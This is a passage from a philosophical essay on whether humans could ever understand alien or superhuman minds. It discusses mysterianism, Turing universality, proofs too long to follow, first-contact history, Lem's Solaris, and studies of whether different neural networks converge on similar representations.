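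Demircioglu replied to Kriegel in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*. According to Bevandić's account, one example in the reply is a child who understands her own question about where something is, though some possible answers might involve the theory of relativity. Another is a person who can count only to ten but knows perfectly well what it means to ask how much John weighs. Kriegel could say that such people don't *fully* understand their questions, but by that standard hardly anybody fully understands even ordinary questions, such as where they left their keys.

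Demircioglu also defends the comparison with animals. Some animals can't detect redness because they are colour-blind, regardless of whether they understand questions about it. Other animals are very good at smelling things, although they presumably don't understand questions about smells either. So an animal can be closed to something for reasons unrelated to questions, and the same might be true of humans, who are also animals.

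This is a fair reply to Kriegel, but colour-blindness is a poor model for a limit on theoretical understanding. Humans cannot see radio waves, yet they understand them well enough to use them for broadcasting. The colour-blind animal lacks something similar to what Nagel lacks when he tries to imagine a bat's sonar, so the example mainly supports the claim about imagination. For truths that people reach by reasoning, the ability to ask questions does seem relevant, and other animals have much less of it.

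McGinn offers a different reply in *Interrogative Closure*, where he suggests that people can sometimes ask a question only badly. A child may ask why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday, and nobody can answer the question as it stands. McGinn suspects that adults are in the same position when they ask how the brain "produces" the mind or "gives rise" to it. They have borrowed these words from other subjects, and all they know is that changes in the brain accompany changes in the mind. If humans have no concept for the relation between the two, they could feel that there is something to explain without being able to say what it is.

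This would explain why the question troubles us more than trigonometry troubles rats. But the idea is hard to test because, as McGinn recognises, we have no properly worded question to compare with ours. It also gives some hope, since the child's question about Tuesday shows that she has begun to learn the days of the week, and her mother can correct her in a minute.

### What it would take to prove a limit

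Vlerick accepts that human minds have built-in constraints, but denies that these constraints must make us miss important truths. He imagines two creatures that think about space differently. One locates a point by two numbers, as on a graph, and the other zooms in on it through a series of nested frames. Perhaps neither could ever think as the other does, but both can pick out the same point.

Vlerick borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who likened descriptions of the world to clothes. A tailor can make many kinds of garment for one body, and whether each one fits depends on the body. Similarly, humans may have only some of the possible ways to describe the world and still be able to describe all of it. Vlerick claims only that Fodor has not ruled this out.

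In geometry, a limit on people's tools can limit what they can do. The ancient Greeks could divide any angle into two equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and they looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can do this for a 60-degree angle with those tools. Starting from one length, they can produce only lengths you could calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Dividing 60 degrees into three equal parts would require a length that no combination of these operations gives.

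A constraint can therefore guarantee a limit, as Fodor thought. But Wantzel could prove the limit in geometry only because he knew exactly what the tools could do. Nobody has a similar account of the human mind, so Fodor's third step is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. A small change to the tools also removes the limit in geometry. If you make two marks on the ruler, you can divide the angle into three by a method that goes back to Archimedes.

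### Bewildered by a true theory

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two kinds of understanding and accuse McGinn of confusing them. He wants to show that humans can never have the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that they cannot make intuitive sense of it. Either kind of understanding can occur without the other, so there are four possible situations.

| | People can find a theory intelligible | People cannot |
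|---|---|---|
| The true theory is within reach | The circulation of the blood | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| The true theory is out of reach | A false theory that everybody finds obvious | A complete mystery |

McGinn calls it "numbingly difficult" to make sense of consciousness arising from matter. That difficulty is evidence that consciousness belongs in the right-hand column, but it doesn't tell us which row. He also accepts that physicists know about things that are extremely hard to imagine, so in physics he doesn't treat bewilderment as proof that the truth is out of reach.

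Pavlov (2024), in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, defends McGinn. Physicists can accept that space-time is curved without picturing it, because calculations and experiments support the theory. Philosophers of mind have many conflicting theories, and Pavlov asks how anyone could confirm that one of them is true. On McGinn's view, intuitive understanding would let people recognise the right one. Until they have it, they can only take a theory on trust.

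Pavlov is right that theories of consciousness are hard to test. But intuitive understanding is a bad way to choose between theories, as the long success of Ptolemy's astronomy showed. Also, Pavlov's argument shows only that nobody has a decisive test now, while McGinn needs to show that nobody ever could have one.

A more serious reply to Vlerick and Boudry is that having a description of something doesn't mean we understand it if nobody grasps the description. If aliens left us a book containing the true theory of consciousness, and no human could make sense of a single page, we would have a correct theory, but it would be silly to say that humans understood consciousness.

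Vlerick and Boudry could agree about the book, since they require a web of ideas that fits the facts, and the book's owners would have only the printed pages. But when they write about grasping a theory, they don't distinguish knowing what it claims from finding it natural. A physicist may never get used to the idea that a particle can be in two places at once. Yet she knows what the equations claim, can apply them to an atom she has never studied, and can spot a colleague's mistake. She understands the theory even though she finds it strange, whereas the owner of the alien book doesn't know what it says. So Vlerick and Boudry have a good answer to McGinn's bewilderment, but they have not shown that a theory nobody could follow would be within human reach.

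### Pencils, cranes and other people

Another reply to the mysterians is that they underestimate people by ignoring their tools. McGinn once compared our mental abilities to our physical ones, saying that people walk well, swim with some effort, and shouldn't attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks judging human knowledge by the unaided brain is like judging a crane by the strength of its operator.

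Some of McGinn's own examples show how much tools can help. His *Cognitive Closure Generalized* lists several modest limits, such as the small capacity of short-term memory and how easily sentences become too complicated to follow. Most people can't follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they hear it. But someone who writes it down and matches each animal with its verb can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

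A mysterian could say that a lack of space to store information isn't what makes consciousness hard to understand. Vlerick expects this reply, and says that tools not only store information but also change how people think. Kant believed that the human mind had to conceive of space and time as separate and absolute. Einstein rejected this idea with the help of other people's mathematics and measurements.

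Metaphors can help too. A student who thinks of electric current as water in a pipe can guess why a thin wire resists it more than a thick one. The metaphor fails when she cuts the wire and nothing leaks out, so she needs another to explain that. Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine such aids without end. For example, a metaphor may suggest an equation that a colleague then solves on a computer. They challenge the mysterians to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination would bring us any closer to a solution.

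It is fair to ask that of McGinn, who says that one particular problem is permanently insoluble. It is less fair to ask it of someone who thinks only that some truths or other are probably beyond us, because nobody can survey tools that do not exist yet. An endless supply of combinations also doesn't guarantee that they cover everything, just as the endless series of even numbers includes no odd ones.

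Tools help only those who can use them. A dog with a pencil, a telescope and the help of a thousand other dogs would be no closer to understanding prime numbers. Anyone who thinks that tools could let humans understand anything must therefore believe that humans already have the abilities needed to use them.

If there is a limit despite all these tools, we may find that progress slows rather than stops at a definite point. *The end of inquiry?*, an earlier version of the paper by Boudry and colleagues, compares this to meeting a swamp rather than a wall. After a century of slow progress, a scientist would not know whether she had reached the limit or whether progress would speed up again. Superhumans might also understand far more than we do even if McGinn is wrong and no truth is strictly closed to human minds.

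### What universality proves

Damien Sullivan had a reason to think that humans already have the ability they need. He thought that people, or many of them, could act as universal Turing machines. A superhuman would then differ from us as a fast computer with plenty of memory differs from a slow one with little, while a difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. He saw no evidence of anything that stood to humans as a computer stands to a wristwatch. The argument relies on a mathematical result, which we can take in steps:

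1. In 1936 Alan Turing described a very simple machine, which he modelled on a clerk doing sums on paper. It reads one symbol at a time and follows a finite list of rules about what to write, where to move next, and when to stop.
2. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other, if somebody gives it a description of the machine to imitate. This is a universal Turing machine.
3. A person with a pencil can follow the universal machine's rules.
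4. So a person can carry out any computation that any computer can, provided she has enough time and paper and makes no mistakes.
5. If an alien mind works by computation, a person could carry out every step of its thinking.

The first four steps of the argument are secure. The fifth depends on an assumption about minds that many scientists accept but nobody has proved. Even if we grant it, the argument shows only that the person could carry out the procedure, and she might do so without understanding it, as many people do long division without knowing why it works.

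The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known illustration of this in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write sensible replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Some critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. But this doesn't help Sullivan. If a clerk worked through an alien's thoughts with a pencil, these critics could say at most that the alien's understanding had been reproduced on paper, and the clerk still wouldn't understand those thoughts.

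A "universal" machine can do whatever any other computer can, but Turing's paper also showed that there are questions no computer can answer. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If aliens are computers, this limit applies to them too.

Sullivan pictured all truths as a square, with the provable ones forming a branching tree inside it. A newborn superhuman might find everything that humans had learned over thousands of years obvious, and quickly explore several more layers of branches. Sullivan thought a patient human could probably follow it there. He admitted that some ideas might have more parts than a human could remember, but he considered this no more than the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. The larger machine has about 4,000 times as much memory, and the smaller one could run its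 programs only by repeatedly swapping pieces in and out of storage, which might take longer than the user's lifetime.

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can use computers to make up for both. Deutsch thinks that insisting we still couldn't follow an alien's explanations is much like saying that the world has no explanation, or appealing to the supernatural.

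Deutsch's claim depends on more than Turing's result, because he thinks creating explanations is a further ability that nobody yet knows how to program. His claim is therefore a conjecture, though the success of science gives it some support. The complaint about the supernatural seems unfair. One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could use it to argue that everything has an explanation a nine-year-old can understand, yet Gödel's theorem is beyond them and is not supernatural.

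Universality answers Vinge's comparison with the dog better than the evidence on adaptation does, because people can follow any written list of rules and dogs cannot. Hanson appealed to abstract thought for a similar purpose. But if an explanation is too long for a person to work through, we need to know whether they can leave most of it to a computer, as Deutsch suggests, and still understand it.

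### An argument too long to follow

Suppose an alien gives us a proof in which every step is as easy as "all ravens are black, this is a raven, so this is black". None of it is too strange for us to understand, but a person checking one step every ten seconds, without rest, would need about 116 days for a million steps and about 317 years for a billion.

A person who checks one step every ten seconds, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need almost seventeen months to check a million steps and nearly 1,400 years to check a billion. Even if she worked sixteen hours a day, every day from birth until her eightieth birthday, she would check only about 168 million.

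She could share the work. Ten thousand people who never slept could check the billion steps once in under twelve days. At a rate of one mistake per million steps, they would make about a thousand mistakes, so they should check everything twice. They would then have good reason to believe the conclusion, but none of them would know why it was true, because each would have seen only a small fraction of the steps.

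The group probably wouldn't understand the proof either. By the test in the last section, they would have to be able to apply its ideas to a new case, and each person has only checked their own lines. The engineers at Boeing are in a better position, because the wing designers can tell the engine designers what they need to know in a few pages. A group can understand something too large for one person if its members can summarise their parts for one another. The same applies to a person working with a computer, which is why machine-written proofs trouble some mathematicians.

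### When a long argument can be shortened

Some long calculations can be done much faster with a shortcut. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, at ten seconds per addition, would take the same 116 days. But you can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each of the 500,000 pairs adds up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. This method takes less than a minute, and because you can see why the total is right, you can use it for any other run of whole numbers.

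New concepts can shorten an argument in a similar way. If one concept stands for ten steps, and a larger concept stands for ten of those, then after six layers a single concept stands for a million steps. But someone still has to learn what each concept contains, so whether the concepts save time depends on how often the argument reuses them.

Suppose the million-step proof uses the same hundred-step argument ten thousand times. Our reader can check that argument once, in about seventeen minutes, and give it a name. She then needs ten seconds at each of the ten thousand places to confirm that it applies, so she finishes in about 28 hours instead of 116 days. If the proof contains ten thousand different arguments, naming them saves her no time on a first reading.

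Real proofs tend to fall between these extremes. Mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About a hundred people wrote the original proof, which ran to more than ten thousand journal pages. Others have been working since the 1980s on a simpler version, but they expected it to fill about five thousand pages, and few people will ever read it.

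Some things cannot be shortened at all. Consider a string of a thousand digits, each 0 or 1. If it is "01" repeated five hundred times, a few words describe it. But there are 2<sup>1000</sup> such strings, and fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> descriptions shorter than 990 digits. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. Aliens could write the descriptions in a different language, which would make different strings easy to describe, but the same limit would apply.

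Most of these strings are noise that nobody wants to understand. The laws of physics are very short compared with the number of events they cover, so nature is far from random in this sense. Scientists may also have looked mostly where patterns were easy to find.

A short description can still leave a great deal of work to do. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they settle whether White can always force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer. In mathematics, it is possible to prove that some work of this kind cannot be avoided:

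1. Suppose there were a method for calculating, from the length of a statement, the greatest length that its shortest proof could have.
2. A computer could then find out whether any statement had a proof, by checking every possible proof up to that length.
3. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement.
4. So there is no such method, and some theorems have no proof less than a trillion times as long as the theorem itself.

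Larger concepts don't avoid this result, because a computer can also check proofs that use them. Stronger assumptions can make some proofs far shorter, as Gödel pointed out in the same year, but by the same reasoning, the new system has its own theorems with enormous proofs.

Nobody could read a proof like that in a lifetime, so there are theorems that no human will ever prove unaided from a given set of assumptions. Whether they are beyond us "in principle" depends on what the phrase allows. With a million-year life and a perfect memory, we could check these proofs too, but we might no longer count as human in the sense that interested Vinge's critics. Some of these theorems may also have no deeper explanation, in which case an alien that read the whole proof might learn only that the theorem was true.

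Arguments that are only moderately hard to compress are more troubling. Adults can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Suppose an explanation consists of forty ideas that all affect one another and that nobody can combine into fewer. An alien that could think about all forty together might find it easy. A person could write them down and study a few at a time. With patience, she could learn how they fit together and answer questions about them correctly, so she would have a good deal of representational understanding, but she might never grasp the whole explanation at once, as the alien could.

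## Where does the comparison with alien minds break down?

An alien that could think about forty connected ideas at once would differ from us only in degree, yet we might still be unable to understand it. So the third premise of the adaptation argument, that alien minds differ from the familiar cases only in degree, would do little to show that we could understand them, even if it were true. It is more useful to ask what helped us in the familiar cases, and whether we would have the same help with an alien mind.

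The comparison with alien minds could fail at any of several points. When people got to know strangers, the strangers had bodies and childhoods like their own and usually wanted to be understood. What people were adapting to mostly stayed the same while they learned, and they could soon see their mistakes. They also had enough time, and what they had to learn was small enough to get an overview of. Most of the accounts come from people who survived.

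### Bodies and childhoods

We can understand other people by using our own minds as a model. When a stranger stubs his toe and swears, we understand why because most of us have done the same. This works well with people because they feel pain and embarrassment as we do and were once children. An alien might have a very different body, feel no pain and have had no childhood. If its behavior reminded us of embarrassment, we would have little reason to trust the resemblance.

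However, people have learned a good deal about some creatures without using themselves as a model. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out how honeybees direct each other to food. A bee that has found food runs in a straight line up, down or across the vertical comb, waggling as she goes, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the longer she waggles, the further away the food is. Von Frisch didn't have to imagine being a bee to check this, because he could put out dishes of sugar water at known places and watch the dances.

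But general rules have exceptions. When the Englishwoman's rule failed with the scarf, she could imagine herself in the aunt's place. If a rule about an alien failed, we would have to collect more examples and look for a better rule. Understanding would be slower and less reliable, but still possible. We might still be unable to imagine the alien's experience from the inside, as with Nagel's bat.

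### Teachers who gain nothing by teaching

Strangers often help a newcomer understand them by slowing down, pointing at things, repeating themselves and laughing kindly at mistakes. They may do this because they want to trade with the newcomer or marry her.

An alien might have no reason to teach us. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue with the writer Keith Cooper, considers why a civilisation would send messages to the stars. Animals mostly help their relatives or those who may return the favour. Neither motive applies to a listener who may not exist and whose answer would take centuries to arrive. Some aliens might want to spread a religion, or to say goodbye before they died out, but we shouldn't expect alien societies to make themselves easy to discover. Riner (1985), in *The Contact Hypothesis*, was more hopeful and concluded that lasting contact that benefits both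 sides is quite possible. An alien that benefited from us would have a reason to teach us.

People have also understood others who were trying to stop them. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read enciphered German messages. Many messages contained predictable phrases, such as the opening of a weather report, so the codebreakers could guess a stretch of text and test which settings of the cipher machine would have produced it. Archaeologists learn about people who never meant to teach them anything, often from their rubbish. Some researchers hope the same skills would help with extraterrestrials, the subject of a collection edited by Vakoch (2015), *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*.

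But the codebreakers knew German and what a weather report was for, and an archaeologist who finds a cooking pot knows about hunger. Eavesdropping can replace teaching when the two sides already have a lot in common, so an alien that was both unhelpful and very unlike us would be much harder to understand than one that was only unhelpful.

### A subject that holds still

The player on the globe-shaped floor could learn its geometry only if the programmer didn't change it. Experts' hunches also depend on a regular environment. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust such hunches, wrote a paper together in which they agreed that reliable ones require an environment regular enough to predict and long practice with good feedback. Chess players have both, but people who pick shares or forecast politics over many years usually don't,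 however confident they feel.

Feedback from extraterrestrials would be slow. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a reply to a question sent there would take about eight and a half years to arrive. A woman who sent her first question at 25, and another as soon as each answer arrived, would have five answers by age 70.

Scientists can cope with slow feedback. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, sixteen years after he died. No astronomer has watched a star from birth to death, but astronomers have worked out how stars change over their lives by observing many stars of different ages. A society can learn in these ways from mistakes that take longer than a lifetime to show up, because the laws governing comets and stars don't change in the meantime.

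A mind may be harder to test than a new environment, particularly if it notices that somebody is studying it. In an old story, a psychologist leaves a chimpanzee in a room full of toys, looks through the keyhole, and sees the chimpanzee's eye looking back at him. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who pointed out that shy birds, easily bored people and undercover agents don't submit to repeatable tests. But such subjects can still behave predictably. Shy birds, for example, fly off whenever someone approaches, so birdwatchers build hides to observe them.

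### Which side changes faster

People take anywhere from a few minutes to a few generations to adapt, and an artificial mind could change faster than that. The woman in the prism glasses corrected her reach almost at once, but people in the Goroka Valley heard the Moon landing on the radio 39 years after the first white visitors arrived. If people needed twenty years to understand an artificial mind that rebuilt itself every year, they would understand only the mind it had been twenty years before. Vinge expected a greater kind of change than any that people had adapted to so far.

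People can understand how something changes even when its details change quickly. Influenza viruses change so fast that manufacturers often have to update their vaccines from one year to the next. Virologists can't be certain which strain will spread next winter, but they know how copying errors alter the proteins that antibodies recognise. People might likewise know how an alien mind revised itself without knowing what it currently thought. Historians might eventually understand its old versions quite well if it left evidence to study.

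If an alien mind thought much faster than we do, its speed would mainly limit our ability to predict and cope with it, because people have to do both as events happen. Speed is weaker evidence that a patient teacher could never explain the mind to us, but a later explanation would be little comfort to anyone who had to deal with the mind now.

### Too large to survey

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and looking at each one for a second would take about 2,700 years. A toddler can still tell that his mother is cross, because he uses a summary, "cross", that leaves out the cells.

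A small brain isn't necessarily easy to understand either. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* usually has only 302 nerve cells. Biologists published a map of how they connect in 1986, but nobody has been able to predict everything the worm will do from the map alone. Whether we can understand a mind therefore depends less on its size than on whether somebody can find a good summary of it.

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) gives a reason to expect that any intelligent mind would contain summaries. He describes how people treat a whole train of thought as a single thing, much as English puts one clause inside another, which lets them use the same mental machinery on the result. Minsky thought that a mind unable to do this could not think about its own thoughts, so it would lack general intelligence, however good its particular skills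 were.

But an alien's summaries only have to suit the alien, and we might have no short way to put them.

### Who was left to tell the story

The Beothuk of Newfoundland lived partly by fishing until European settlers took over much of the coast. They mostly avoided the settlers and withdrew inland, where hunger and tuberculosis killed many of them. Much of what we know from their side comes from Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, who drew pictures of these events for the explorer William Cormack and died in 1829. The New Guinea highlanders, by contrast, survived contact and later laughed with a film crew about how they had mistaken the Leahys for spirits.

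Accounts of first contact come from people who are able to describe it, so they overrepresent good outcomes. Studies of ordinary adaptation have the same problem. In the survey of exchange students, 465 of the 2,480 answered no questionnaires after leaving home, and they may have been having a worse time than those who answered.

People can understand newcomers and still be destroyed by contact with them. The Beothuk may have understood the settlers well enough to see that avoiding them was wise, and tuberculosis kills people whatever they understand. The missing accounts mainly lead us to overestimate how well people cope. The successes still count, because a highlander who came to understand the Leahys did so regardless of what happened in Newfoundland. But the argument's first premise is that people *regularly* adjust, and we can't tell how regularly by counting only the successes.

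### A century on Solaris

Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is the hardest fictional case for anyone who thinks people can get to know an alien. An ocean that seems to be alive covers the planet Solaris. The planet circles two suns, so its orbit ought to be unstable, but the ocean somehow corrects it. When the novel begins, scientists have been studying the ocean for about a century. They have named and measured the enormous shapes it throws up and filled libraries with theories, but they have understood almost nothing.

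In the novel, scientists lower electronic instruments into the ocean to make contact. The ocean alters the instruments, which then record a huge number of signals that nobody can interpret. The same stimulus might produce a violent response one time and silence another, and no reaction ever repeats. The narrator calls the sum of known facts "strictly negative". Later the ocean sends the crew of the research station copies of people from their memories, including the narrator's dead wife. The crew cannot tell whether the copies are a gift, an experiment or something with no purpose.

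Several of the differences contribute to this failure. The ocean has neither a body nor a childhood like the scientists', so their own feelings are no guide to it. It shows no sign of wanting to teach them, and it is too large to survey. The narrator says that someone inside one of its great structures can take in only nearby changes, while thousands of others happen at the same time.

But people have overcome most of these obstacles elsewhere. Simons compares first contact with the discovery of electromagnetism. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current moves a compass needle, and most natural philosophers had no concepts that fitted this result. Electricity has no childhood and cannot teach anyone, so researchers such as André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had to vary their experiments until they found a way to describe the effect. They succeeded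 because the same arrangement of wire always moved the needle in the same way. Lem's scientists never had this advantage, so the ocean's irregular behaviour best explains their failure.

The ocean is probably not irregular in every respect, since something that behaved at random could not keep a planet in orbit. Its reactions may follow rules but depend on so many things at once that no experimenter could set up the same situation twice. In that case, the main obstacle is size. The speed of the ocean's changes also makes experiments harder, but a century of study would have partly made up for that. Missing records are not the problem, because the scientists have recorded their failures at great length.

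Lem chose how the ocean would behave, so the novel shows only that we can conceive of such a failure. Simons thinks Lem was too pessimistic. In his view, people can't assume they already have the right questions to ask an alien, but they may find them through work. He thinks nothing guarantees either success or failure.

The novel also illustrates the difference between unfamiliarity and incomprehensibility. After a hundred years, the scientists are thoroughly used to the ocean and often bored by it. They have textbooks about it and rival schools of thought, but they still can't comprehend it.

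### Counting machines

The differences so far are reasons for pessimism, but minds that share no history might still have a lot in common. Minsky thought we could talk with extraterrestrials as long as they wanted to cooperate, because every mind has limited space, time and materials. He called his two arguments economics and sparseness.

According to the economics argument, a mind with limited resources has to simplify. If a scene has fifty features that each may or may not matter, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations. A creature that treated every combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it would learn nothing from experience. A mind does better if it divides the scene into objects that stay much the same while other things change. It also needs some idea of causes, to work out what its actions will do, and of goals, to decide how to spend its time.

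According to the sparseness argument, some ideas have no close alternatives, so any mind that starts with simple ideas will find the same ones. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested something like this by listing the simplest Turing machines and looking at what each one did. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the remaining machines that did anything interesting counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

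Minsky also suggests trying to invent a slightly different arithmetic, for example by leaving out the number 4. If you then say that 2 and 2 make 5, 5 becomes an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Once you correct everything else to match, you have only renamed the old numbers. You could instead decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, but then 6 must equal zero and 4 plus 5 makes 3, so the system is useless for counting sheep. Since no similar system works as well, Minsky expects aliens to have the same arithmetic we do.

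The physicist brothers Benford and Benford argue that even a very advanced civilisation would have to choose between tasks, because an army of robots that built copies of themselves would still use energy and materials. The brothers think the need to economise may influence nearly every alien attempt at communication.

The experiment with Turing machines is less convincing than it looks. Turing modelled his machines on a clerk doing sums, so it is not very surprising that the simplest ones count. Simons quotes Gregory Benford's suggestion that intelligent sea creatures might only compare things, judging one current stronger than another without measuring either. They might find the laws of flowing water as obvious as we find falling. Minsky could answer that such creatures would need numbers once they began building complicated machines, but he hasn't shown that they would have to build any.

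Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He conceded that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it still has to survive and gain control of its surroundings. He also conceded that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many alternatives. Even if aliens share our arithmetic, that is far from enough for an ordinary conversation.

### Science on other planets

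The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought we should presume that the science of remote aliens is out of our reach, like the science of the remote future. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others had argued that aliens would discover the same science as we do because they live in the same universe, so science could be our first topic of conversation. Rescher replied in *Extraterrestrial Science* that science comes from an interaction between nature and those who study it. Nature may be the same everywhere, but what creatures find out also depends on their bodies, their societies and what they want to know.

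In *Science is indeed special*, a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, Keaton (2017) imagines creatures that fit this description. They are microscopic and can see a single particle of light or feel a single atom. Everything they notice happens in sudden, unpredictable jumps, so they don't think of time as flowing smoothly. Other aliens might have no science to compare with ours. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?* questions whether even technologically advanced aliens would want to understand the universe or talk about physics.

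Keaton's creatures also show a weakness in Rescher's argument. They would be born with an intuition for quantum jumps, but human physicists discovered them too, using instruments and mathematics, although nothing in daily life had prepared us for them. Two species can therefore reach the same knowledge from very different starting points. Rescher's comparison with future science has a similar weakness, since relativity was out of reach in 1800 and no longer is.

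Minsky and Rescher may both be right about different parts of an alien's thinking. Shared limits are a reason to expect shared ideas about counting, objects and the use of resources. They are much weaker evidence of which of countless possible questions an alien has spent a million years answering, and those answers might take us a very long time to learn.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

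We have no alien science to compare with our own, so researchers can only compare systems such as artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting a large set of numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on the same way of representing the world as they improve. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are like shadows of a more fundamental reality.

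A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. If it gives two pictures similar lists, it treats them as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and compared networks that had learned from pictures with networks that had learned from text. They used a measure that works like this:

1. Find the ten pictures that the vision network treats as most similar to a given picture.
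2. Find the ten captions that the language network treats as most similar to that picture's caption.
3. Count how many of the ten pictures and ten captions belong together, and divide by ten.
4. Average the result over all the pictures.

Complete agreement would score 1, and chance would score about 0.01. Better language networks tended to agree more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

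The proposed explanation for the trend resembles Minsky's sparseness. Many representations are good enough for one task, but far fewer are good enough for a thousand, so networks that learn to do more things have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

Later tests have weakened the evidence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures. The agreement score for one pair, a vision network and a language network, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision network can find a car at the same angle, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Agreement did not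 fall in this way between networks that had both learned from pictures, or both from text. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and compare the networks to animals whose perceived worlds only partly overlap.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found another problem. Some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that each picture had the wrong caption, and measured the scores networks get by chance. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of how similarly networks arrange everything they represent, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. So networks seem to be growing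 more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the whole arrangement. Koepke and colleagues reply that, among only 1,024 pictures, even the nearest neighbours reveal little more than broad categories.

The dispute is partly about what counts as agreement between networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier tests failed to separate whether networks relate the same things to each other from whether they put those things the same distance apart. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible standards of agreement by strictness and find that the evidence for the hypothesis meets one of the loosest, although the hypothesis claims agreement by one of the strictest.

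Networks can also represent their input similarly but use it differently. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had similar representations before they reached a decision (0.875 on a scale where 1 is identical) but much less similar ones afterwards (0.274). The test used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable for comparing networks of different sizes, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

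Agreement between neural networks may not even be a sign of success. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 networks, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. The better networks had similar representations of substances like those in their training data. For very different substances, nearly all the networks fell back on similar representations that contained little information, so their agreement came from missing the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent reality.

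This is weak evidence about extraterrestrials, because the networks in the original tests learned from human data. People photographed things that interested them, using cameras made for human eyes, and people wrote the captions. The networks could therefore represent dogs and weddings in similar ways because humans do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make systems think as humans do, which could push those systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also accept that two networks with access to fundamentally different information cannot reach the same representation, and an alien's senses might well give it different information from ours.

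The networks that learned about molecules are slightly better evidence, since atoms don't depend on human interests. But people still chose which substances to include and designed the networks. A mind that arose without our help would be a more useful comparison, and octopuses come closest on Earth. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and each line later evolved its own eyes with a lens that focuses light on a sensitive surface at the back. Physics limits the ways to make a sharp image, as Minsky would expect. But having similar eyes doesn't mean that octopuses think as we do about what they see.

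### Which differences matter

None of the six differences refutes the weak conclusion that unfamiliarity alone does not prove something is incomprehensible. Each gives a reason other than unfamiliarity why we might fail to understand an alien, such as its size or its refusal to answer.

The strong conclusion is more vulnerable because it covers every possible mind, so a single exception would defeat it.

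| Difference | What it does to the strong conclusion |
|---|---|
| No shared body or childhood | Defeats it if understanding a mind includes imagining its experience from the inside |
| No wish to help us understand | Makes success less likely, but does not show that we couldn't follow an explanation |
| Unstable behaviour | Defeats it if people could never find a pattern in what the mind does |
| Faster change | Can keep us from understanding the mind as it is now, but not necessarily as it was |
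| Too large to survey | Defeats it if nobody could summarise the mind in a form that people can use |
| Missing records | Removes some of the evidence for it |

Size is the most serious difference, because the replies to the others tend to depend on finding a short description. Von Frisch could understand the bees' dance without knowing what a bee feels because the rules of the dance fit in a paragraph. A willing teacher needs something short enough to teach, and we would not recognize a pattern that takes a thousand years to state. The ideas Minsky thought we would share with aliens might let us begin a conversation about numbers and prices, but he expected us to share less as ideas get complicated.

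## What has happened when people met artificial minds that outperform them?

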